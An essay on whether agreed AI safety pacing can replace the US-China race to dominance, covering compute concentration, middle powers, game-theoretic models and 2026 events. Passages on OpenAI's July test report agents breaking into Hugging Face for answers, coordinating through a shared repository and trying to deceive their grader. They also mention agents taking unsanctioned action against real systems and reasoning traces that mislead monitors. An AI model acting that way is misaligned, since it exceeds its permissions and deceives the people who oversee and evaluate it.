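# Can a race to safety replace a race to dominance in AI? The position of countries without frontier capability

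## The two races and the countries outside them

Only the United States and China have companies that build the most capable AI models. These models are called frontier models, and the companies that train them are called frontier developers. People and firms elsewhere may use the models every day, and their governments may regulate that use, but foreign companies decide what the next model will be able to do and how much testing it gets before release.

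Politicians and analysts often call the contest between the United States and China a race. In a race to dominance, each side tries to reach the most powerful AI first and to gain lasting military or economic superiority from it. US President Donald Trump said in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026).

It is less clear what winning would mean. In *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht distinguishes several aims that compete inside both governments. A government that expects AI to decide wars, through cyberattack or superior strategy, will treat its models as weapons and share them with few others. A government that wants economic supremacy will sell as widely as it can, because its power, like a large oil exporter's, comes from other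 economies' reliance on its products. A government can also trade access for allegiance by offering chips and models to countries that shut out its rival. The two governments may therefore see a country outside the race as a security risk, a customer or an ally to win over, depending on which aim prevails.

"Race to safety" is a looser term, because people use it both for a kind of competition and for an agreement to compete less. In the first sense, firms or states try to outdo one another in making AI safe because somebody rewards them for it. Some buyers would plausibly do so. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, identifies hospitals, power grids, railways and ports as places where reliability, security and legal control of a system can matter more than its price. A developer can enter this kind of race on its own, and it profits from being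 ahead.

Under agreed restraint, by contrast, rivals accept a common limit. One example is pacing, which means advancing AI capabilities no faster than the safety measures meant to contain their risks. A developer that slows down alone may just lose its place, so its willingness to slow down depends on what it can find out about the others. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called for pacing in autumn 2026. By December, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, he had published a second essay on the legislation this would need, and OpenAI had proposed a statistical measure of its models' progress that could help with pacing. Limits that each company sets for itself seem to hold less well. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, writes in *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times) that nine of the twelve leading AI companies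 have set thresholds for extra caution but move them as the race intensifies.

Rivalry and restraint can also coexist. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* summarises an essay in which Lane Fox, a British technology entrepreneur, points to aviation, where regulators test and review every new tool and the whole industry learns from its accidents. Airlines still compete for passengers, but all of them must meet minimum safety rules.

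The word "replace" is also ambiguous. It could mean that Washington and Beijing change their own goal and accept slower progress in return for a lower risk of loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. It could also mean that the two go on racing while other countries put their effort into something else. In a Korea Times column, Miailhe argues for both a slowdown between the two powers and shared work on AI security by other countries, which would pool their public research institutes, computing budgets and expertise. That pooling could succeed completely while frontier development continues at the same speed. It would affect the race to dominance only if it changed what frontier developers do, for instance if the pooled experts verified promises that neither power would trust the other to check.

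### How concentrated the frontier is

AI development runs on specialised chips, and the computing power they supply ("compute") is the best-measured part of the imbalance. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, shows that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves less than a fifth for all other countries combined. The American share seems to be rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts it at 78 percent of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, according to the same report, but many of them are weaker models.

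An older pair of figures, about 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China, still circulates; Miailhe used it in September 2026. The figures come from Epoch AI's count of large computing clusters as of May 2025, in which Germany, Japan and France were already marginal. Since the methods differ, the drop from 15 to 10 percent does not show that China's share shrank. Location is also an imperfect guide to who uses the compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the cluster figures, cautions that many of these machines serve remote users through the cloud, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rent roughly a fifth of their compute in other countries. Ownership is starker still, with five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) holding 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end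 of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

Investment follows the same pattern. Private AI investment in 2025 was nearly $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to the Stanford AI Index, an annual statistical survey cited by Brookings, though the Chinese figure omits much state-directed funding. The same five American companies may spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, much of it for AI. The European Union's programme for AI "gigafactories", large by the standards of other countries, aims for about 30 billion euros of public and private money over several years.

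Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. These counts need some caution because Epoch AI picks the models by hand, for technical advance, historical significance or heavy citation, and a model with authors in two countries can count for both. Epoch AI also keeps adding older models to its database, which probably explains why South Korea's science ministry later gave the 2025 totals as 59 for the United States, 35 for China and 8 for South Korea, according to Brookings. Not all notable models are frontier models. The Korean ones are strong for the money behind them, but they do not match the best American or Chinese models.

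### Capable AI without a frontier developer

A country without a frontier developer can still have very capable AI, because some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how far these trail the best closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer's own service or its partners. Raschka looked up each open-weight model's score on a common index of benchmarks and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. A closed model had reached its level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

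Other estimates of the gap are somewhat higher. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own capability index, and a Mozilla report described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* puts it at 4.4 months. All of these estimates may understate how far behind the open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which are harder to tune a model for. As Raschka notes, developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

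Leading open-weight models are also hard to run. Kimi K3, the predecessor of the current leader, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla suggests running it on 64 or more AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla says most people who hold such a model cannot run it. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top of the index Mozilla used, a much wider gap than four months would suggest. Most users therefore rent an open-weight model from a cloud company, which is cheap. In July 2026 an average test task cost $0.04 on DeepSeek's most capable system and $2.75 on Anthropic's Fable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*.

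Closed models are better than open ones, but foreign users can lose access to them. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Brookings, Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Nobody can recall model weights that have been downloaded, but the US can restrict the chips needed to run them. Since November 2026 exporters have needed a US licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States, as ChinaTalk explains.

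So countries without frontier capability lack a say in how developers make capable AI more than they lack the use of it. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, stress that a model acquires its dangerous capabilities in training and that every product built on it inherits them. A government that can license hospitals, banks and app stores, but not the developer, regulates the risk only after the model has been trained.

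### What the other countries hold

Countries without frontier capability differ greatly in how much leverage they have. Brazil has a large market, so a developer that wants its more than 200 million people as customers has to take Brazilian law into account. Schwab and colleagues observe that Brazil is legislating on AI ahead of several members of the G7. The European Union uses its larger market in the same way through its AI Act.

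South Korean companies are among the leaders in high-bandwidth memory, a component of advanced AI processors, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip. How much a government can do with such a position depends on who owns the factories. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data centres. For 47 countries and territories, it records which elements their firms supply and which are produced or carried out within their borders. Swiss firms supply nine elements, but only one is produced in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four, including the packaging and testing of chips, though Vietnamese firms supply just one. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link establishes government control. Many countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia have firms in only one or two of the chain's 14 layers.

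The United Kingdom has expertise in testing AI that few other governments have. Its AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026, the institute reported that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people nineteen times across ten evaluation runs, a finding that Schwab and colleagues cite.

Kazakhstan can offer both powers its membership, and both have been glad to accept it. It signed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on AI supply chains, and joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 founding members. It may not be able to stay in both. Brookings describes a draft letter from the US State Department, reported by Reuters in August, that would bar Pax Silica signatories from also belonging to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting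 expectations.

Cameroon has little influence over AI beyond its votes. It is not among the 47 countries and territories that Liu and Turobov profile, which suggests that it has little hold on the industry, though it doesn't prove that Cameroon supplies nothing. Eleven non-member states helped negotiate the AI treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, but none of them were African. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers in 2025, after the treaty had opened for signature, according to Schwab and colleagues.

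Writers on AI policy usually call the better-placed of these countries "middle powers", but they disagree about which countries qualify. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition either, and variously use military and material strength, regional influence, conduct in international bodies, or what a state calls itself. Leicht's AI Frontiers essay applies the term to advanced economies and suggests the G20 without the United States and China as a shorthand, which gives 17 countries. The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle, in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), includes every middle-income country and every member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, again excluding the United States and China.

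Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power as a country that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models. This definition is more useful than one based on wealth, since Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers that the study found anywhere. Which countries qualify depends on where one draws the frontier. Schwab and colleagues use a threshold from Californian law, 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, and estimate that the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere both fall below it.

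Even this definition excludes most poor states, because they have neither the market nor the influence. The UN has 191 members besides the United States and China, but Schwab and colleagues map only twenty jurisdictions. A strategy for middle powers is therefore not a strategy for a country like Cameroon. It also may not suit the global majority, the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and the Pacific, where most people live. Leicht expects low-income countries to have particularly little leverage and thinks moving into skilled digital work may not help them, since AI is likely to disrupt that work most.

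### Objections to the race metaphor

Some critics think talk of a race is a large part of the problem. Coyle's Bennett School essay argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or telecommunications. Such technologies make many economies richer as they spread, so one country's gain need not be another's loss. A few American and Chinese companies are competing for market share, and commentators have recast this as a contest between nations. Coyle calls the metaphor "actively harmful" for middle powers because it reduces their interest in AI to choosing a side. A government that accepts it may neglect duller work, such as finding out which imported components it depends on, or using public procurement and competition law to keep alternatives open.

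Verity Harding, who directs the AI and Geopolitics Project at Cambridge and was DeepMind's first global head of policy, calls the race framing a self-fulfilling prophecy in an essay that Computer Weekly reported on. Harding argues that leaders who think they are in a life-or-death race will act accordingly, and since nobody knows where the finish line is, they will never see a moment when it is safe to slow down or help anyone else.

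Coyle's argument is stronger against the economic version of the race than the military one, where a lead of a few months could matter if it brings a decisive capability. In early December 2026, American security agencies and several large technology companies urged a rapid change to stronger encryption after recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz concludes that such discoveries could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. Describing AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity does not answer this argument for staying ahead, because electricity had military uses but never brought one country within months of being able to read everyone else's communications.

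Harding's objection holds up better against this, because it applies even if the danger is real. Two governments that each fear the other's lead will both hurry, whether or not there is anything to win. The objection also applies to careless use of the phrase "race to safety". Although countries can lead or lag in a rivalry over safety, agreed restraint has no winner, and a country that thinks of restraint as a race may look for a way to come first. Harding would prefer policymakers to think of the Space Race, in which diplomacy turned a high-stakes rivalry into a framework of rules. This model fits poorly with wanting to get rid of races, but it does suggest that two powers can agree on limits while still competing.

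## When would rivals slow down? The models and the events of 2026

Harding argues that two governments will both hurry if each fears the other's lead. But if they also fear the technology enough, each may do better by slowing down. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can define "enough" more precisely. In the best-known early model, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, several teams race to build powerful AI, and each can gain speed by skimping on safety. Hostility between the teams makes a disaster more likely, and so, in some cases, does knowing more about one another's progress.

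### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American think tank RAND, presents a very simple model. Two countries compete to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one that takes resources away from reducing risk.

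One of the two is certain to succeed first. It receives a payoff A, and the other, which can still adopt the technology later, receives a smaller payoff B. The difference A − B is the first-mover advantage. Two countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of being first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either of them accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for misuse, war between great powers and loss of control. One country's expected payoffs are then:

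| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps to baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Accelerates** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

A country that accelerates against a baseline rival gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain exceeds c, both countries accelerate whatever each expects the other to do, even though both would be better off at the baseline pace. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second 40, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent. The gain is 0.2 × 60, or 12. If c is 5, both accelerate and each can expect 65, compared with 70 if both had stayed at the baseline pace.

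If c is 20, a country no longer gains by accelerating while its rival shows restraint. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither country gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, however large c becomes, because the model assumes that one accelerating country is enough to bring about the whole cost. Once its rival has accelerated, a country bears c whatever it does, so it does better to accelerate too and improve its chance of coming first. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the danger might instead be greater when both accelerate, which would change the game's payoffs.

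They also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, earning ordinary returns from existing AI in the meantime. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, and two restrained countries earn more while they wait than two accelerating ones, the threat of permanent acceleration can keep both at the baseline. This is less reassuring in 2026 than it might have been a few years ago, because the closer the two governments think AGI is, the less those ordinary returns matter to them compared with reaching AGI first.

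### Four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask whether a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. They define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields. Their two players are a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which can race or pause. Four variables decide what they do:

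- The capability gap is the size of the frontrunner's lead.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control is a multiple of the value of a safe win. It can be greater than 1, since extinction could cost a state more than victory would bring it.
- Technological uncertainty is meant to capture doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In the formulas somebody always wins, however, and more uncertainty only makes it harder to predict who.

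The biggest difference from the RAND model is that the danger depends on how careful the winner was. A state that pauses and still wins causes no catastrophe, so pausing can reduce the risk even when the rival races. As a result, a race between two frightened states is no longer always stable.

This gives four possible worlds. In Preemption, both states race because they fear losing more than they fear catastrophe. In Trust, each would pause if the other did but would race if the other raced. In Safe Harmony, both pause whatever the other does. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty (0.1 on the model's scale), the formulas give Preemption if the harm from losing control is less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win, Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times, and Safe Harmony above that.

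The fourth world, Subversion, requires a gap between the two rivals. The frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. If the frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of winning at equal effort, it pauses even against a racing rival once the cost passes 1.4, while the laggard keeps racing until the cost passes 3.6. At parity, the laggard would have joined a mutual pause at 1.6. A wider lead therefore makes the frontrunner more willing to slow down and the laggard less willing, because the laggard can expect little from a careful race that it will probably lose.

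Reducing the winner's advantage helps both. For evenly matched states, reducing it from 1 to 0.7 lowers the cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable from 1.6 to 0.8.

These results depend heavily on the model's fixed 15 percent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. If a pausing state wins, the chance is zero. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are around 5 percent, and between 38 and 51 percent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes about that bad. In an older survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad result was 31 percent. But the researchers were forecasting how advanced AI would turn out, while the model requires an estimate of how much danger a state adds by racing when it could have paused.

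The 15 percent also does two jobs at once. The safety that a racing state gives up is, in the formulas, also the speed it gains, so a more dangerous race is automatically a faster one. Nothing guarantees that in practice. The formulas in the paper's appendix allow other values, and they also allow one to vary the risk while holding the speed gain still. For the same two evenly matched states, the cost of lost control has to reach these levels:

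| Chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins | Speed gained by racing | Each pauses if the other does | Each pauses even if the other races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Shrinks with the risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 5% | Same as at 15% | 6.8 | 32 |
| 15% | As in the paper | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | Grows with the risk | 0.6 | 21 |
| 30% | Same as at 15% | 0.3 | 3.1 |

If racing is only a third as dangerous as Roussel and colleagues assume but just as fast, then losing control has to be nearly seven times as bad as winning is good before even a mutual pause is stable. A government that believes extinction is at stake would easily judge losing control to be that bad, while one that imagines a damaging but recoverable accident would not. Enough fear makes restraint rational under any of these values, but nobody has measured the numbers that determine how close the world is to that point.

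Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly perceive the danger, and cite open letters by scientists, American opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and that year's British summit at Bletchley Park. This is thin evidence for a model with two players, because most of it is American or British, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The model's "moratorium" is also closer to pacing than to a ban, since one state still reaches superintelligence when both pause, only more slowly and with full precautions.

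### When pacing pays

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-maximising firms that can change their speed of development at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (the fastest possible), instead of making a single decision. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Even if development stops, a model already above the threshold remains dangerous until safety catches up with it.

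Until then, profits depend on both firms' capabilities. A year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. Since α is larger than β, two firms that advance together both earn more.

The simplest case is a constant hazard, meaning that the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far the firms have gone beyond the threshold. Profits grow at the rate α − β if both firms race, and at g(α − β) if both pace, which here means moving exactly as fast as safety does. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to yearly growth, at the risk of losing everything. A constant hazard acts like an extra discount rate on future profits, so it can be compared directly with that extra growth. When the hazard equals (1 − g)(α − β), joint pacing pays both firms as much as joint racing, and at any higher hazard it pays them more.

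Suppose α − β is 0.10, so that profits grow by about 10 percent a year when both firms race. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of development (g = 0.5), pacing lowers each firm's growth by 5 points and is worthwhile once the hazard reaches 5 percent a year. If g is 0.8, pacing lowers growth by only 2 points and the threshold falls to 2 percent. Even 2 percent is a high risk, and 5 percent a year adds up to a 39 percent chance of disaster within a decade. Firms facing a hazard slightly below their threshold would still prefer to race. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits, and note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain.

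Above this threshold, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing often remains one too. When both firms slow down, each gives up some growth but recovers part of it because its rival has also slowed. A firm that slows down alone recovers nothing, so it loses (1 − g)α a year, and if it was ahead, the risk falls only until the rival catches up. Racing remains an equilibrium as long as the hazard is no higher than (1 − g)α. With α = 0.30, β = 0.20 and g = 0.5, that limit is 15 percent a year. If the hazard is between 5 and 15 percent, the firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.

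Firms may keep racing even when slowing down would reduce their profit only slightly. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a firm slightly ahead earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races throughout. If it instead moves at the pace of safety until its rival draws level and then races again, it earns 0.3396. That is only 1.5 percent less, but a firm that maximises profit will still race.

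Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive but doesn't remove the racing equilibrium. At g = 0.8 the two limits are 2 and 6 percent, so a hazard of 4 percent, which allowed only racing when safety advanced more slowly, now allows either racing or pacing. If the hazard were constant, both limits would shrink towards zero as safety approached the maximum speed of development, and racing would eventually stop being an equilibrium at any given hazard. Fudenberg and Koh show that this fails when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. When safety research is fast, a racing firm gains little on a pacing one each year, but it also pulls away from safety only slowly, so the danger of racing shrinks along with the temptation. If the hazard rises gently enough with distance, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as development can.

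Pacing also requires the leader to give up its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's strategy, the firm ahead stops at some point and waits while the firm behind races to draw level. If safety research has fallen too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

The model so far assumes that each firm can see the other's progress. In practice AI companies use models internally for some time before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between development and release. A firm that breaks the pace can now race unseen for the length of the lag, and it keeps the lead it has gained when its rival finds out and starts racing too. With the values of α and β above, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 15 percent a year, their formula implies that pacing can survive a lag of about one year at a hazard of 6 percent a year, but only about six months at 5.5 percent. An independent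 evaluator who works inside the company and reports on its internal progress would shorten the lag.

This seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that knowledge of a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous. The results differ because teams in their model choose a level of safety only once, so a team that learns the race is close can respond only by reducing safety. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model choose repeatedly, so a firm that can see its rival can also hold back for as long as the rival does.

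### What an outside country could change

None of the three models includes a country outside the race. Abraham et al. and Roussel et al. both suggest adding players, but they mainly mean more competitors, which Roussel et al. expect would make a moratorium harder. A country that does not race would instead enter the models by changing what the racers stand to gain or lose.

Countries without frontier capability can probably influence the winner's advantage more than any other variable. If those with large markets keep them open to whoever comes second, and refuse exclusive alliances with either power, coming second is less disastrous. This raises B in the RAND model and lowers the winner's advantage in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Outside countries can also pay for safety research that both sides use, which raises g. They can publish evidence of accidents, which may change how bad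 Washington and Beijing think losing control of AI would be. They could help uncover hidden capabilities sooner, but only if both powers let in their inspectors.

The capability gap is harder for countries without frontier capability to change, unless they control part of the chip supply chain. Those that do have reason to be careful about joining export controls that widen the American lead. In the models, a wider lead may make the United States more willing to slow down, but it makes a mutual pause less attractive to China.

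The thresholds in these models also account only for the harm a disaster would do to the two rivals, and leave out harm to countries such as Cameroon or Brazil. The rest of the world therefore has reason to want restraint at lower levels of risk than the rivals do.

### The call for pacing

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they expected to find some of the test's answers. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, recounts that they coordinated through a shared software repository and afterwards tried to deceive the program grading them. That month, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

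On 12 September Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that he had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently on their own or do much damage. Now he thought another year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to make their systems safer. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Each frontier developer would first give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement that included China. Amodei imagined four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons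 to a full pause.

Rivals agreed surprisingly quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators the same access the same day. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the right path. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* adds that Hassabis thought the details still needed work. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also backed the evaluators but insisted that a handful of companies must not control the technology.

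Competition law is one obstacle, since regulators may treat an agreement between rivals to develop more slowly as a cartel. Amodei asked for an exemption. Altman replied that companies need not wait for one, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Fudenberg and Koh's model gives Altman some support, because its firms slow down without any contract, each expecting the other to respond. The American Conservative objects that costly rules would protect Anthropic and other established companies from newcomers and open-weight models. A slowdown could well do that and still reduce the risk, which is a reason to examine who writes the rules and who pays for compliance.

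A more basic difficulty is that Amodei wants a slowdown that does not let China overtake the United States. His essay therefore also calls for restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, protection against theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, describes this plan as a case of Subversion, in which the leader slows down and tries to shut out a laggard that it expects to keep racing. The columnist argues that Subversion ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, and that cutting its chip supply does not achieve this. The formulas support the argument, since the wider the gap, the worse a catastrophe would have to be for the laggard to pause. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy fits Amodei's plan no better, because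 in that strategy the leader waits for its rival to catch up.

Amodei's position makes more sense if China is not expected to agree soon. A long lead gives American companies time to be careful whatever Chinese companies do. That lead is generally six to twelve months, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, while the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic delays a model by weeks, then, it has more to fear from OpenAI than from any Chinese developer. The problem comes later, when the US asks China to join. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global governance.

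### What the companies did

OpenAI had already stopped some work by the time Amodei's essay appeared. In August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It also introduced automatic monitoring that should alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The monitoring relies partly on the reasoning that models write out as they work, and researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's actual goals. OpenAI also kept a significant number of tasks paused until it could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety work.

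OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short in tests of whether it behaved as intended. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

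Anthropic did not pause in August, arguing that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that had made OpenAI pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both companies were slowing some work but neither was stopping. On 30 November, in his second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January. It was also transferring more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and controls on the pace of development.

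Outsiders cannot easily check such a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the actual one. Anthropic also kept releasing products in the meantime, including two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The same post concedes that the company probably delayed something, because it told investors in its prospectus about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

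A six-week delay that rivals cannot observe is an example of the hidden lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and it gives rivals no reason to slow down in return. Evaluators inside the companies were supposed to solve this problem. But according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they have not received all the access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

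There is some evidence that companies competed on safety. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which it shows that a responsible practice is possible and market pressure makes others follow. In his main example, new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and those companies become much more interested in it. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's evaluators within a day looks like an example of this, even though the access later fell short. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but doubts its value, because Anthropic also races towards superintelligence, which pushes others to do the same, and because a company could set an example on safety from second place.

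The pauses are harder to classify because they were a kind of restraint, but OpenAI and Anthropic had not agreed to them, and each decided when to resume without asking what the other would do. They also fit the models poorly, because in all three a disaster hits both players, while the break-in at Hugging Face was more OpenAI's problem than Anthropic's. A company that has just lost control of its own agents, and has to answer for it, has good reason to stop for two weeks even if its competitors carry on. This ordinary self-interest is only partly encouraging, because it works after accidents that are small enough to learn from and that people can trace to one developer.

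Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous version had scored 33 percent, so the new model was still far more capable of attacks. A company in the trailing country gave up some capability for safety, which the laggard in Subversion would not do. But the precaution addressed misuse by people, not loss of control, and Moonshot still reached the top of the open-weight rankings.

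### Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected the slowdown within days of Amodei's first essay. He called fears of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that he also blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the concerns. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". His remark and Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins amount to treating the winner's advantage as the largest possible, which is the case where Roussel and colleagues find the least room for agreement. Politicians may talk this way to impress voters or to improve their bargaining position.

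The two governments kept talking anyway. After a summit in September, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI always under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The meeting has produced nothing specific apart from a reported understanding on military decisions. On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

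Neither side has accepted a limit, so this is not yet restraint. It may still matter if the two governments are in what Roussel and colleagues call the Trust world, where each would hold back if it could count on the other. Abraham and colleagues argue that cooperation then requires a shared assessment of the danger and some way to verify promises. A dialogue and an incident channel could help the governments reach that assessment.

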